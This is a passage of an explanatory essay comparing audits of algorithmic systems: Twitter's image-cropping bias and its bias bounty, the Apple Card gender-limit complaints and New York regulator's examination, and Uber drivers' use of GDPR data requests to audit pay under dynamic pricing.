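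An earlier complaint about the same software led to no change on the platform. In January 2019 a researcher pointed out that Twitter's preview of a news article had cut off the heads of two women and focused on their chests, but had not cut off the heads of the two men in the picture. Few people joined in, and there was little further testing. The people who started the 2019 and 2020 audits had similarly large followings, so audience size does not explain the difference. Shen and colleagues leave the question open, but suggest that people in 2020 copied and varied each other's tests, as they do with memes, and that the Black Lives Matter movement had made them more attentive to racial bias.

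Li and colleagues measured how participants in four user audits divided the work. They collected 17,984 tweets, of which 11,323, by 10,160 people, concerned Twitter's cropping. About 94 per cent of those people posted only once. The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets from the four audits into five roles by hand, then trained a classifier, which was 88 per cent accurate, to sort the rest.

| Role | What the tweet does | Share of cropping tweets |
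|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Expresses anger, surprise or amusement | 69.2% |
| Evidence collection | Gives a result that supports or opposes a hypothesis | 9.7% |
| Contextualization | Relates the case to wider social or technical issues | 8.1% |
| Hypothesizing | Proposes a cause or a new test | 5.7% |
| Amplification | Shares news and information or brings in other people | 4.7% |

The researchers analyzed only the text of the tweets, so the classifier may have labeled a tweet with a test image and an angry caption as escalation. Even so, most participants evidently drew attention to the issue rather than providing evidence.

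That attention probably contributed to Twitter's repair. By these percentages, about 1,100 of the cropping tweets offered evidence. Roughly as many did so in another of the four cases, that of Portrait AI, an app that redrew photos as European paintings and often made people of colour look white. When Li and colleagues wrote, the app's maker had apologized in the app's description but had not fixed the problem. The Portrait AI case had attracted only 1,226 participants in 20 months and very little press coverage, while the cropping case drew more than eight times as many participants in ten weeks. Four cases are too few to prove that attention led to the repair, and Twitter also had far more staff to respond than Portrait AI, which seems to have been made by a single developer.

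### The company's audit

Yee and colleagues all worked for Twitter, so theirs was a first-party audit. They could run the model as often as they liked and see its scores, while users saw only the finished crop. They used photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records people's gender and ethnic group. The sample had 621 photos of Black women, 1,348 of Black men, 213 of white women and 606 of white men.

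To compare two of these groups, the researchers drew one photo at random from each, joined the two side by side and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times for each of the six pairs of groups. Their standard was demographic parity, which here means that each group's photo should contain that point half the time.

The table combines their figures with the rounded figures in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). The last column gives each result as an impact ratio.

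| Comparison | Share won by the first group | Impact ratio for the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% | 0.72 |
| White and Black people | 54% | 0.85 |
| White women and Black women | 57% | 0.75 |
| White men and Black men | 52% | 0.92 |
| White women and Black men | 63.5% | 0.57 |

Most of these differences look modest as percentages, but some look larger as ratios. Three of the five comparisons would fall below the threshold in the four-fifths rule, though that rule does not apply to photo previews.

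With 10,000 pairs, chance accounts for a deviation of only about one percentage point, so even the 52 per cent for white men is statistically significant. This margin covers only the random drawing of pairs, not the choice of photographs. The 213 photos of white women each appeared about 47 times in every comparison involving that group, so a different set could have given a noticeably different result.

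The researchers also tried to find out what caused the differences. Resizing the photos to the same height changed little. But when they scored each photo without joining it to another, the racial difference among women shrank and the one among men reversed to favour Black men. The preference for women remained. Because most of the photos had dark backgrounds, the researchers suspected that contrast had favoured light skin in the joined images. They called this explanation speculative and did not examine whether the eye-movement training data had contributed to the differences.

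### Whether users found what the company had missed

Shen and colleagues argue that everyday users can find problems that formal audits miss. In their view, Twitter's early tests failed because people later used the cropping software in ways the company had not anticipated. Those tests don't support this explanation very well, because Twitter's staff had paired white faces with Black ones and randomized their order before release, which is close to what users did in 2020.

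A simpler explanation is that the early tests were too small. If the true rate was 54 per cent, a test with 200 pairs would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in five. The company had the right hypothesis and the means to test it but needed many more trials, and users' complaints led it to run 50 times as many.

Users were right that the cropping model favoured white people over Black people, but their examples were a poor guide to the size of the gap. Madland's screenshot and the test with McConnell and Obama each compared a white man with a Black man, the pairing in which the audit found the smallest racial gap. On gender, people had reported crops that favoured men, but the model favoured women in the audit's sample, which the shared examples could not have shown.

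The complaint about women's bodies better shows the value of users' observations. Yee and colleagues selected 100 photos of men and 100 of women in which the model had marked more than one region as salient. In each group, at most three crops missed the head, and these focused on things such as the number on a sports shirt. The company concluded that it had no evidence of a bias towards women's bodies. But *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, an independent study by Birhane, Prabhu and Whaley, found that such crops were common in full-length photos of women standing in front of backdrops covered in logos. Twitter had not designed its small sample of celebrity photos to represent this situation, in which the text behind a woman could draw the crop away from her face.

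Even a low average rate would not have fully answered that complaint. Shen and colleagues distinguish harms that people can establish only by comparing many results, such as software favouring white faces, from harms for which one example is enough. A preview that cuts off a woman's head and shows her chest may be objectionable by itself, even if the software chose that crop because of a number on her shirt. Yee and colleagues accepted this, noting that viewers do not know why the software chose a crop and will interpret it in light of a long history of treating women as sexual objects.

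### Why Twitter stopped cropping most photos

Twitter decided to rely less on automatic cropping before it had the audit's results. VentureBeat reported that Davis had called for an end to cropping within days of Madland's post. On October 1, 2020, Twitter promised to give people more control over their images, but still maintained that its analyses had shown no racial or gender bias. It began testing uncropped photos in March 2021 and introduced them for all users of its mobile apps in May, the month it published the audit. Public pressure therefore explains the original promise better than the measured differences do, though the audit gave Twitter reasons to carry it out.

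One of those reasons was that the software always used the single highest-scoring point, a practice whose effects Yee and colleagues call "argmax bias". Two people in a photo might have almost identical scores, but the software would show the higher-scoring one every time anybody posted it. If a popular account shared the photo, millions of people might see one person and not the other.

The researchers considered several ways to correct this. The software could choose a point at random, favoring higher-scoring ones, but then the same photo might produce different previews. It could average the best points, but the crop might land on the empty space between two people. Users could choose the focal point themselves, which would give them full control but more work.

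Their main objection to automatic cropping would apply even to a model that treated every group equally. The effect of a crop depends on what the photo means, which the model cannot account for. Cropping a dark-skinned person out of a picture of software engineers, for example, means something different from cropping the same person out of a picture of criminals. Automatic cropping also takes a choice away from the person who posted the photo. Twitter concluded that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people".

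Twitter therefore began showing photos of standard proportions in full and gave people an accurate preview before they posted. Very long or wide images were still a problem because they become too small to read when shown whole. The company had not completely removed the cropping model by that summer.

### The bias bounty

Yee considered the audit limited, partly because it had reduced race to Black and white. In Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), Yee describes wanting a formal way for people to report problems that the company's ethics team had not thought of. Rumman Chowdhury, who directed the team, proposed a competition modelled on the bug bounties that companies pay to people who find security flaws. Twitter opened the contest on July 30, 2021, gave entrants a week to look for harms in the cropping model, and offered prizes of $500 to $3,500.

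The competition had features of both kinds of audit. Twitter ordered it, wrote the scoring rules and appointed the judges, as in an institutional audit, but outsiders chose what to look for, as in a user audit. They had much better access than users had in 2020 because Twitter gave them the model and the cropping code. They could examine the scores behind a crop and run tests without posting anything.

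Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the winners from about 30 entries. Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize with a counterfactual approach, comparing the model's response to a face with its response to an altered version. The model favoured slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces. The second-placed entry found that the model rarely chose people with white hair in group photos, and also studied how it treated people with disabilities. The third found that the model favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Other prizes went to entrants who showed that the model favoured emojis with lighter skin, and that adding a simple border to an image could prevent cropping.

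Of these characteristics, the best-known user tests and the company's audit had examined only skin tone and gender. The competition therefore provides stronger evidence than the original complaints did that outsiders can identify harms a company has overlooked. It also suggests that access matters, since having the model allowed entrants to turn a suspicion into a controlled test. But many entrants were not ordinary users. Entries came from universities, start-ups and larger companies as well as individuals, although some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning.

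The scoring rules influenced which harms entrants had reason to pursue. Sasha Costanza-Chock, then director of research and design at the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised Twitter for rewarding entrants who explained how a bias would hurt a community. Entries also earned more points if the harm affected more people, and Costanza-Chock objected that this discouraged work on small groups, such as trans people, who may suffer some of the worst harms. The team added honourable mentions for entries that had scored too low to win but contained important findings.

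Because Twitter had already stopped cropping most photos, the entries could do little to further change the previews people saw. The company said it would use the scoring rules in its internal reviews of other models. It also hoped that other organizations using the same public eye-movement data would learn from the results, since the entries suggested that the model had learned many of its biases from those data.

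No law required Twitter to hold the competition, and it went ahead only because senior executives agreed. Kayser-Bril argued in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that the competition mostly showed how powerless regulators were. The audit also depended on executives, although Twitter published both its paper and its code, which is unusual for a first-party audit.

Other companies later offered bias bounties, according to *First, There Were Bug Bounties. Now, Here Come the Bias Bounties* in Communications of the ACM. Chowdhury had hoped to turn Twitter's bounty into a permanent programme, but Elon Musk took over the company in 2022 and disbanded its AI ethics team. In *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024) cite this as an example of how little power users have over the systems that affect them.

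## The Apple Card: customers' complaints and a regulator's examination

Apple Card applicants each got a single credit limit, whereas Twitter users could test the cropping software as often as they liked. Customers who suspected sex discrimination in November 2019 therefore had little to compare their limits with except their spouses'. The regulator that investigated their complaints had records of nearly 400,000 applications and found no unlawful discrimination.

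Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs had launched the credit card that August. Customers applied on an iPhone and could start spending within minutes. Apple advertised the card as "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman Sachs decided which customers got one and set their credit limits.

### What the customers could see

On November 7, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson began posting on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife Jamie's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community-property state, where the law generally treats what either spouse earns during the marriage as belonging to both. *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* (Telford, 2019) reports that she had the higher credit score but could not get her limit raised. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's, although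 they had no separate accounts or assets. Dozens of people told similar stories. Two days after the first post, Linda Lacewell, the head of the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), announced an investigation.

Each couple knew their own finances and the two outcomes, but not which facts the bank had used, how it had weighted them, or what limits it had offered other people with similar records.

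RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) called the Heinemeier Hanssons' comparison a "mini-audit" of whether the same relevant inputs led to the same credit limit. That assumes the couple's shared assets were the relevant input. But spouses are less closely matched than the paired testers in a housing audit, because they can share all their assets and still have very different credit histories.

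The stories on Twitter were also self-selected, and at least one couple had the opposite experience. In *The Apple Card's Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women's Credit Limits*, Wieczner and Morris (2019) describe how Wieczner, who had a $20,000 limit, asked her husband to apply. He got $7,500, though their credit scores were nearly identical and neither carried any debt. One couple's case isn't enough to show that the bank treated women fairly, but it does show that a large gap between spouses could favour the wife.

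Goldman Sachs answered that it assessed each applicant individually and did not know anyone's gender or marital status. In a statement quoted in MacRumors' *Regulators Looking Into Claims of Gender Discrimination in Apple Card Credit Decisions* (2019), the bank said that two family members could therefore receive "significantly different credit decisions". This plausibly explained the gaps but was a weak defence against the charge of bias. As RAND pointed out, leaving sex out of a model does not make it fair, because other information may be closely related to sex.

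### The regulator's examination

NYDFS's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes an institutional audit in which the examiners had far more access than any customer. They reviewed several thousand pages of records and written answers from the two companies, met their representatives, and interviewed witnesses and applicants who had complained. They also obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch to the first complaints. The report does not mention anyone running the bank's model or reading its code. Records of real decisions were arguably better evidence than either on the main question, whether women got worse terms than comparable men.

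The law recognizes two types of lending discrimination. Disparate treatment is the intentional use of a characteristic such as sex. Disparate impact is the lending equivalent of adverse impact in hiring and does not require intent. The examiners found no policy of giving women lower limits and no evidence that the bank had intentionally judged them by a different standard. They tested for disparate impact using regression analysis, which estimates how far women's and men's outcomes differ after accounting for other differences between them. They concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

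The regulator also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. In every case the bank could name the factors responsible, such as credit score, income, debts or missed payments. NYDFS found none of these factors unlawful, and the decisions appeared consistent with the bank's credit policy. The spouses who complained typically had different credit scores and borrowing records from their partners. In some couples only one spouse was on the mortgage, and in others one had several credit cards while the other had one.

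### How both sides could be right

An invented couple, Clara and Daniel, shows how the customers and the regulator could both have reported accurately. They own their house and savings jointly and file a joint tax return. Daniel took out the mortgage in his name alone and has had four credit cards for ten years. Clara makes most of her purchases with his cards as an authorized user, meaning he lets her use them but the accounts are his. She has one card of her own, opened two years ago. She has never paid late, and her credit score is slightly higher than his.

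Their bank, also invented, gives every successful applicant a credit limit of $1,000, plus $3,000 for each card the applicant has held for at least five years and $7,000 for a mortgage in the applicant's name. Daniel's limit is $1,000 + $12,000 + $7,000 = $20,000, and Clara's is $1,000.

Clara and the bank can both be telling the truth. She shares all her assets with her husband and has a better credit score, but her limit is a twentieth of his. The bank ignored her sex, and an examiner who compares her with men who have equally short credit histories will find that they also got $1,000. The findings differ because Clara is comparing people with the same wealth, while the examiner is comparing people with the same credit history.

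A general list of factors, such as "credit history, income and debts", would not tell Clara which of them made the difference. Nor would an ordinary counterfactual explanation. The smallest change that would have raised her limit is for her own card to be three years older, which would have given her $4,000. That is useful advice, but it leaves most of the gap unexplained. She needs an explanation that compares her record with Daniel's:

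> Your limit is $1,000 because the mortgage and the four older cards are in your husband's name alone. You would have received $20,000 if those accounts had been yours, and he would have received $1,000 if he had your record.

If the bank's explanation is true, it explains why the couple's limits differ. The bank would need Daniel's permission to discuss his accounts with his wife. The couple could then check the facts against their credit reports, which Americans can get free every year. They would still have to trust the bank's description of its rule, or find other couples in which the wife holds the older accounts and see whether the gap in limits reverses.

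### The explanations customers received

Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019), in *About the Apple Card*, recalls that representatives told her "It's just the algorithm" and "It's just your credit score." Her husband had a lower score but a higher limit, which the second answer could hardly explain. RAND inferred that the companies were using a black box that could not produce an explanation. The regulator's findings contradict this, since the bank gave reasons for each decision when an official asked.

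NYDFS criticized Goldman Sachs for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. The bank had also made customers wait six months before appealing their terms. NYDFS did not find that the bank had broken the law by withholding reasons, since federal law requires lenders to explain a refusal of credit but not the size of a limit. European law gives people broader rights to information about automated decisions. The regulator thought the bank was unprepared for results that would surprise people, partly because it was under pressure to launch the card by a set date.

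The hurried launch caused a separate problem with payment disputes. In a 2024 order that did not concern discrimination, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) required Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay $89 million for allegedly mishandling disputed transactions and misleading customers about interest-free payment plans. Fortune (2024) reports that the agency found the companies had launched the card despite warnings that the dispute system was not ready.

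Within days of the complaints on Twitter, the bank re-examined the two best-known couples' files, raised both wives' limits to match their husbands', and ended the six-month wait. The regulator published its report 16 months later, so publicity is the more likely cause of these changes. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson writes that the manager who promised her a higher limit mentioned her husband's tweets and gave no real explanation. The increases make it harder to argue that higher limits would have been too risky for the bank, though they do not show that the original limits were discriminatory.

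During the investigation, Apple and Goldman Sachs also published a web page about the kinds of data the bank used and, in June 2020, started Path to Apple Card, a programme that gives some rejected applicants a list of steps towards approval. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had got a card. Neither measure would have helped Clara much, because the page gives no reasons for an individual's limit and the programme is for people the bank has turned down.

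### False alarm or lawful harm

One interpretation is that the regulator, with full access, corrected a false alarm. David Heinemeier Hansson had written that the algorithm "discriminates", and if he meant that it gave women lower limits than men with the same credit record, the evidence is against him. Lenders do not always pass the regulator's test. The law firm Pillsbury describes three other cases in which NYDFS took action against lenders over disparate impact while acknowledging that it found no evidence of intentional discrimination.

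The other interpretation is that the legal test covered less than what customers meant by unfairness. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson objected that nobody would listen to her case, and that she had to call herself a "homemaker" on tax returns although she was a millionaire who contributed greatly to her household. Wieczner and Morris suggested that judging people by their own income and accounts could disadvantage married women in general. The invented bank's rule shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 husbands and 100 wives apply, each with a record like Daniel's or Clara's.

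| | Records like Daniel's ($20,000 limit) | Records like Clara's ($1,000 limit) | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands | 70 | 30 | $14,300 |
| Wives | 30 | 70 | $6,700 |

Wives receive less than half as much on average, but there is no gap between men and women in a regression that controls for credit history. Whether such a rule is legal depends on its justification. Lenders may offer different terms to people with different creditworthiness, and NYDFS stated that considering income, assets and credit history to predict default is not unlawful discrimination.

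The regulator nevertheless accepted part of the wider criticism, warning that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate inequality because a person's income and credit history may reflect past discrimination. Before Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the 1970s, women typically needed a man to co-sign for credit. Even now, an authorized user may build a weaker credit record than the account holder and still end up liable for the debts. The Apple Card exposed this difference between spouses because it did not allow authorized users, so a wife who would have shared her husband's limit on another card had to apply by herself.

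Most of the people who complained had good access to credit elsewhere, and Jamie Heinemeier Hansson said the limit did not affect her livelihood. She was more concerned about women whose livelihoods it would affect, such as a wife trying to leave an abusive husband. A low limit could harm such a woman even if the bank would have given the same limit to a man with her record.

Research on credit cards in general has found a much smaller gap between men and women than the ones reported on Twitter. Blascak and Tranfaglia (2026), in *Decomposing Gender Differences in Bankcard Credit Limits*, studied about a million people with mortgages. After allowing for income, credit score and other characteristics, they found that men's total limits across all their cards were $1,312 higher on average, or about 4.5 per cent. Most of the gap came from people with very high limits, and at the median women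 had slightly more credit. But the researchers excluded joint mortgages, so everyone they studied had a mortgage in their own name, and the results provide little evidence about spouses like Clara.

The false-alarm interpretation is the more convincing one for the charge that the bank treated women differently from men with the same credit record. It does not address the complaint that the bank's criteria put wives at a disadvantage. Outsiders cannot judge that complaint without the average limits of husbands and wives, which the regulator did not publish.

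### What the examination could not rule out

NYDFS published no figures from its regression, so readers cannot tell how close the "similar" outcomes were, how precise the estimate was, or exactly which characteristics the examiners allowed for. Twitter's staff, by contrast, published the code for their audit of photo cropping. The NYDFS report also does not explain how the examiners knew which applicants were women, given that the bank said it did not know. Examiners often infer sex from first names, and errors in those inferences would tend to make a real gap look smaller.

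An average for all women could hide a problem that affects only some of them, just as pooled hiring audits can hide disparities in particular jobs. The complaints were mainly about wives, but the report gives no separate result for married women. The data came only from New York, so they would not have included the couple who started the controversy, and New York is not a community-property state. If Goldman Sachs used the same model everywhere, the restriction to New York matters little for whether the model treated women differently. It matters more for a couple who think a lender should recognize that the law treats their property as shared.

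The examination also left open whether credit history predicts repayment equally well for women and men. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a research organization, told Telford that women are better credit risks after accounting for income and other factors. If that is true of Apple Card customers, a woman is a better risk than a man with the same record, and giving them the same limit undervalues her. The card was only three months old when the complaints began, so its own repayment data could not yet show much about this.

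A regulator examining a similar complaint today would have to rely more on state law. In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that fair-housing groups and others are challenging the change in court, with written arguments scheduled into January 2027. It also reports that NYDFS has reminded the lenders it supervises that disparate impact may still be unlawful in New York. In a state without such a law, a regulator could find that a neutral-looking policy disadvantages women and have no legal basis to act.

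## Uber drivers: an audit built on personal data requests

Uber drivers in the UK have used data protection law to obtain the company's records of their work, whereas Apple Card customers had to rely on a regulator to examine the bank's records. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses the pooled records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, to audit how Uber pays drivers and allocates jobs.

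This was a user audit with substantial outside help. The non-profit Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns for gig workers, requested the records on the drivers' behalf. Computer scientists at the University of Oxford analyzed the records, and drivers helped choose the questions.

The drivers' main concern was a change in how Uber sets pay. Uber used to charge passengers by distance and time and keep a fixed commission, at first 20 per cent and later 25. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and it had apparently extended this to the rest of the UK by that summer. Uber now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors it has not disclosed. It also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid, and later forbade drivers to ask, so drivers could not work out Uber's share.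 One driver who earned £32 from a trip did ask, and learned that the passenger had paid £64. Under the 25 per cent commission, the fare would have been about £43.

### What a driver can request

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. A request for this copy is called a subject access request. The person does not have to give a reason, and the organisation normally has a month to answer and cannot charge a fee. According to *UK based Uber drivers launch Dutch court proceedings* (2020), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, people in the UK have long used such requests to look for evidence before going to court.

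Uber's data on a driver include trips, routes, payments, times logged in and passengers' comments. Fortune (2020), reporting on an early lawsuit over these data, also mentions tags for qualities such as professionalism and navigation skills, and notes that Uber's employees attach to some drivers' profiles. A subject access request does not give a driver other people's records or the pricing model. *Confronting algorithmic management using subject access requests*, a study of food couriers in Switzerland, cites critics who say that data law gives rights to individuals rather than groups, which makes it harder for workers to bargain collectively over automated decisions.

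### What Uber sent

Drivers often struggled to get their data. Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber in France from 2015 to 2019, says in Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* that the company refused his requests or only partly met them. A driver in Geneva did get his data, but a study found it inaccurate, incomplete and hard to interpret, according to Privacy International's *Swiss study finds Uber violates subject access rights*. The British App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) complained in 2020 that Uber refused to handle requests collectively. Uber told the *Guardian* at the time that its privacy team worked hard to provide the data people asked for.

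The Dutch Data Protection Authority, which oversees Uber because the company's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, later sided with the drivers on this point and fined Uber €10 million. It found that the company had obstructed drivers' efforts to use their privacy rights and had not fully disclosed how long it kept their data (Dutch News, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €10m over drivers rights*, 2024). Uber is contesting the fine.

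Each driver signed an affidavit that allowed Worker Info Exchange to make requests and receive the replies. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files, of which about 35 were tables from different parts of Uber's systems. The tables did not give each trip an identifier, so the researchers had to infer which trip each payment was for from the times at which Uber recorded trips and payments.

The researchers also had to work out what the columns meant. Until February 2022, the "original fare" column held the price the passenger paid. Drivers confirmed this, and the commission listed in a separate table was always the advertised 20 or 25 per cent of that price. Then the commission entries disappeared and "original fare" no longer matched what passengers paid. The change coincided with Uber's response to a court ruling on drivers' employment rights. The column held the passenger's price again a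 year later, when dynamic pricing began. The audit therefore has no data on how Uber and its drivers split fares in the year before dynamic pricing.

The records were sensitive because some traced nearly a decade of a person's movements. The researchers built a cleaning tool that ran on one laptop in Worker Info Exchange's office, which only a senior member of staff could use. Before analyzing the pooled data at Oxford, they removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's Uber ID with a code. A driver or Worker Info Exchange could trace the code back to a person, but the researchers could not.

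### What drivers and organisers contributed

Two of the researchers regularly worked in Worker Info Exchange's office over two years, and went to union meetings and protests. They made simple charts from the first records and discussed them with 15 drivers. The discussion determined much of what the audit measured. For example, some drivers suspected that Uber offered them less work after they turned jobs down, so the researchers looked at how acceptance rates related to pay.

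Drivers and Uber also disagreed about what counts as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. A British employment tribunal, whose decision the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time a driver spends logged in and waiting for a job. Drivers at the session called the tribunal's version "the real line" on the chart. Between 2020 and 2024, average pay was £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's. Neither figure deducts fuel, insurance or repairs. An auditor using Uber's definition would have reported hourly pay almost twice as high as one using the tribunal's.

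### Pay and commission after dynamic pricing

The table gives the main results. The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and compare the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. The surplus is what passengers paid minus what drivers received, per hour of trips. The surplus figures compare January 2020–February 2022 with March 2023–October 2024 because of the gap in the fare data.

| Measure | Before | After |
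|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, without waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's surplus per hour of trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Pay fell by 14 per cent if waiting counts as work and by 3 per cent if it does not, so most of the loss came from longer waits between jobs rather than lower pay while driving. In most months since the start of 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for the next job than carrying passengers.

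These averages mix drivers who joined and left at different times, so the researchers also followed 114 drivers who had worked throughout both years. Average pay in this group fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour, with 93 drivers earning less and 21 earning more. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, but their published figures show a drop of £1.45 for this group and £3.14 for all drivers. Perhaps they adjusted only the £3.14 figure for inflation. The drivers whose pay fell and those whose pay rose had earned similar amounts before the change, and they did not clearly differ in experience or hours worked. Those whose pay rose tended to accept slightly more of the jobs Uber offered.

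Uber has said that its share of fares has been stable for many years and that very high shares on particular trips even out over the week. The audit partly supports this, because the mean share was still 25 per cent. But the share now varied widely: on some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Only 46 per cent of drivers still received an average of at least 75 per cent of the fare.

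A stable average share can also hide an increase in what Uber earns, if the company takes a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose a driver makes one trip for £10 and another for £40. With a fixed commission of 25 per cent, Uber gets £12.50. If it instead takes 10 per cent of the cheap trip and 40 per cent of the expensive one, its average share per trip is still 25 per cent, but it gets £17 and the driver gets £4.50 less. In the real data, the audit found that where passengers paid more per minute, Uber's share was higher and drivers earned less per minute.

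That pattern is stronger evidence than the 38 per cent rise in Uber's surplus. The researchers say they adjusted pay for inflation, but don't say whether they adjusted the surplus. UK retail prices rose by about a quarter between the two periods, so if the surplus is unadjusted, most of the increase is inflation. The surplus also isn't profit, because Uber has costs besides drivers' pay.

The evidence that pay became less predictable is weaker still. The researchers trained a model on one year's trips, using more than 60 variables such as distance, duration and time of day, and used it to predict pay in a later year. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. The researchers concluded that what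 drivers had learned before dynamic pricing might no longer help them.

Some of the other scores do not fit this conclusion. A model trained on data from 2017 scored 0.79 for 2023 and 0.83 for 2024, close to the 0.89 from a model trained on 2023 data. Old data could not predict new pay that well if the relationship between a trip and its pay had changed completely. The score of −54 may instead reflect something odd about the 2022 records, in which the fare column had a different meaning.

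### Whether dynamic pricing caused the changes

The 258 drivers are a tiny part of the roughly 100,000 who work for Uber in the UK. They also volunteered, and drivers whose pay had fallen had more reason to do so. The sample was younger than London's private-hire drivers as a whole, with 58 per cent under 40 compared with 32 per cent. The large number of trips, 1.5 million, does little to solve these problems, because one driver's trips resemble each other and don't show what happened to other drivers.

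Binns and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute the changes in pay and waiting to dynamic pricing alone. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed over the same period, so even a perfect sample would not isolate its effect. Drivers at the session blamed their longer waits partly on an influx of new drivers, which could have lengthened waits under the old prices too. The variation in Uber's share is easier to attribute to dynamic pricing, because the share could not vary under the earlier fixed commission.

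The audit also could not show how the pricing model works. In February 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. Drivers wonder whether Uber offers less money to people who have accepted low pay before. To find out, an auditor would need to compare what Uber offered different drivers for the same trip, or inspect the model. Records of completed trips are not enough, because normally only one driver completes each trip.

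### Pay audits without the same data rights

Most American drivers have no equivalent of this right of access, so researchers in the United States have had to collect records in other ways. An early example, the Shipt Calculator, used workers' screenshots to let people who deliver groceries for Shipt track their pay and share the pooled results. The project found that a new pay algorithm had raised some workers' pay and lowered others', much as Binns and colleagues later found at Uber.

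In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they designed with a drivers' union in Colorado. The union had failed to get a transparency bill passed in 2023, and some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. The organisers were interested in misleading bonus offers, but these vanished after 15 to 30 seconds and often arrived while people were driving, which made taking screenshots laborious and dangerous. They chose instead to measure the platform's share of each fare. The researchers first proposed putting a code in each car that passengers could scan to enter what they had paid, but the final tool collects drivers' past trip and payment records.

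In 18 months, FairFare gathered more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers. Organisers told the researchers that FairFare had influenced the wording and passage of a 2024 Colorado law, which requires platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction of a ride before they accept it. The organisers were the researchers' partners and so were not neutral, but they had taken part in the negotiations and had seen the previous bill fail without such data.

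Calacci and colleagues doubt that European law gives workers much of an advantage, because platforms had failed to comply with Worker Info Exchange's requests and workers had little recourse. The Oxford audit suggests they are too pessimistic, since it eventually obtained records from more than five times as many drivers. But an organisation with lawyers had to work for years to get them, and Binns and colleagues advise other researchers not to attempt this lightly.

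### The right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids an organisation from using software alone to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but the organisation must then usually let the person contest the decision and have a human review it. A person who makes a subject access request about such a decision is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

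Drivers tested this right in the Dutch courts. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber did not have to provide further data or information, according to the list of platform work court cases in Eurofound's *All initiatives*. On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed the ruling. It found that Uber had used automated decisions to dismiss drivers and that the human review was little more than symbolic. Uber had to disclose the factors behind these decisions and their relative weight, in enough detail for the drivers to understand and challenge the decisions. The same day, the court ordered Ola, an Indian company that then operated in the UK, to make similar disclosures about the earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" it used to allocate work.

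In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not complied with the ruling in the cases of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. By then Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, rising by €4,000 a day, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, the winning side's account. Uber had supplied more information about the human review but not about the software. It argued that further disclosure would endanger its security and trade secrets, and that the decisions were not automated after all.

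The EU's Court of Justice dealt with the trade-secret argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into that result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation isn't enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation.

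A company that regards the information as a trade secret no longer has the final say on how much of it a driver may see. It must give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides. National law may not simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access.

This kind of explanation would be particularly useful to someone who already has her records. Suppose a platform closes a driver's account and tells her that it would have stayed open if her average rating had been 4.5 instead of 4.3. She can check the 4.3 against the ratings in her own data. If other drivers share theirs, she can also find out whether the platform let any of them keep working with a 4.3.

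### The fine for automated deactivation

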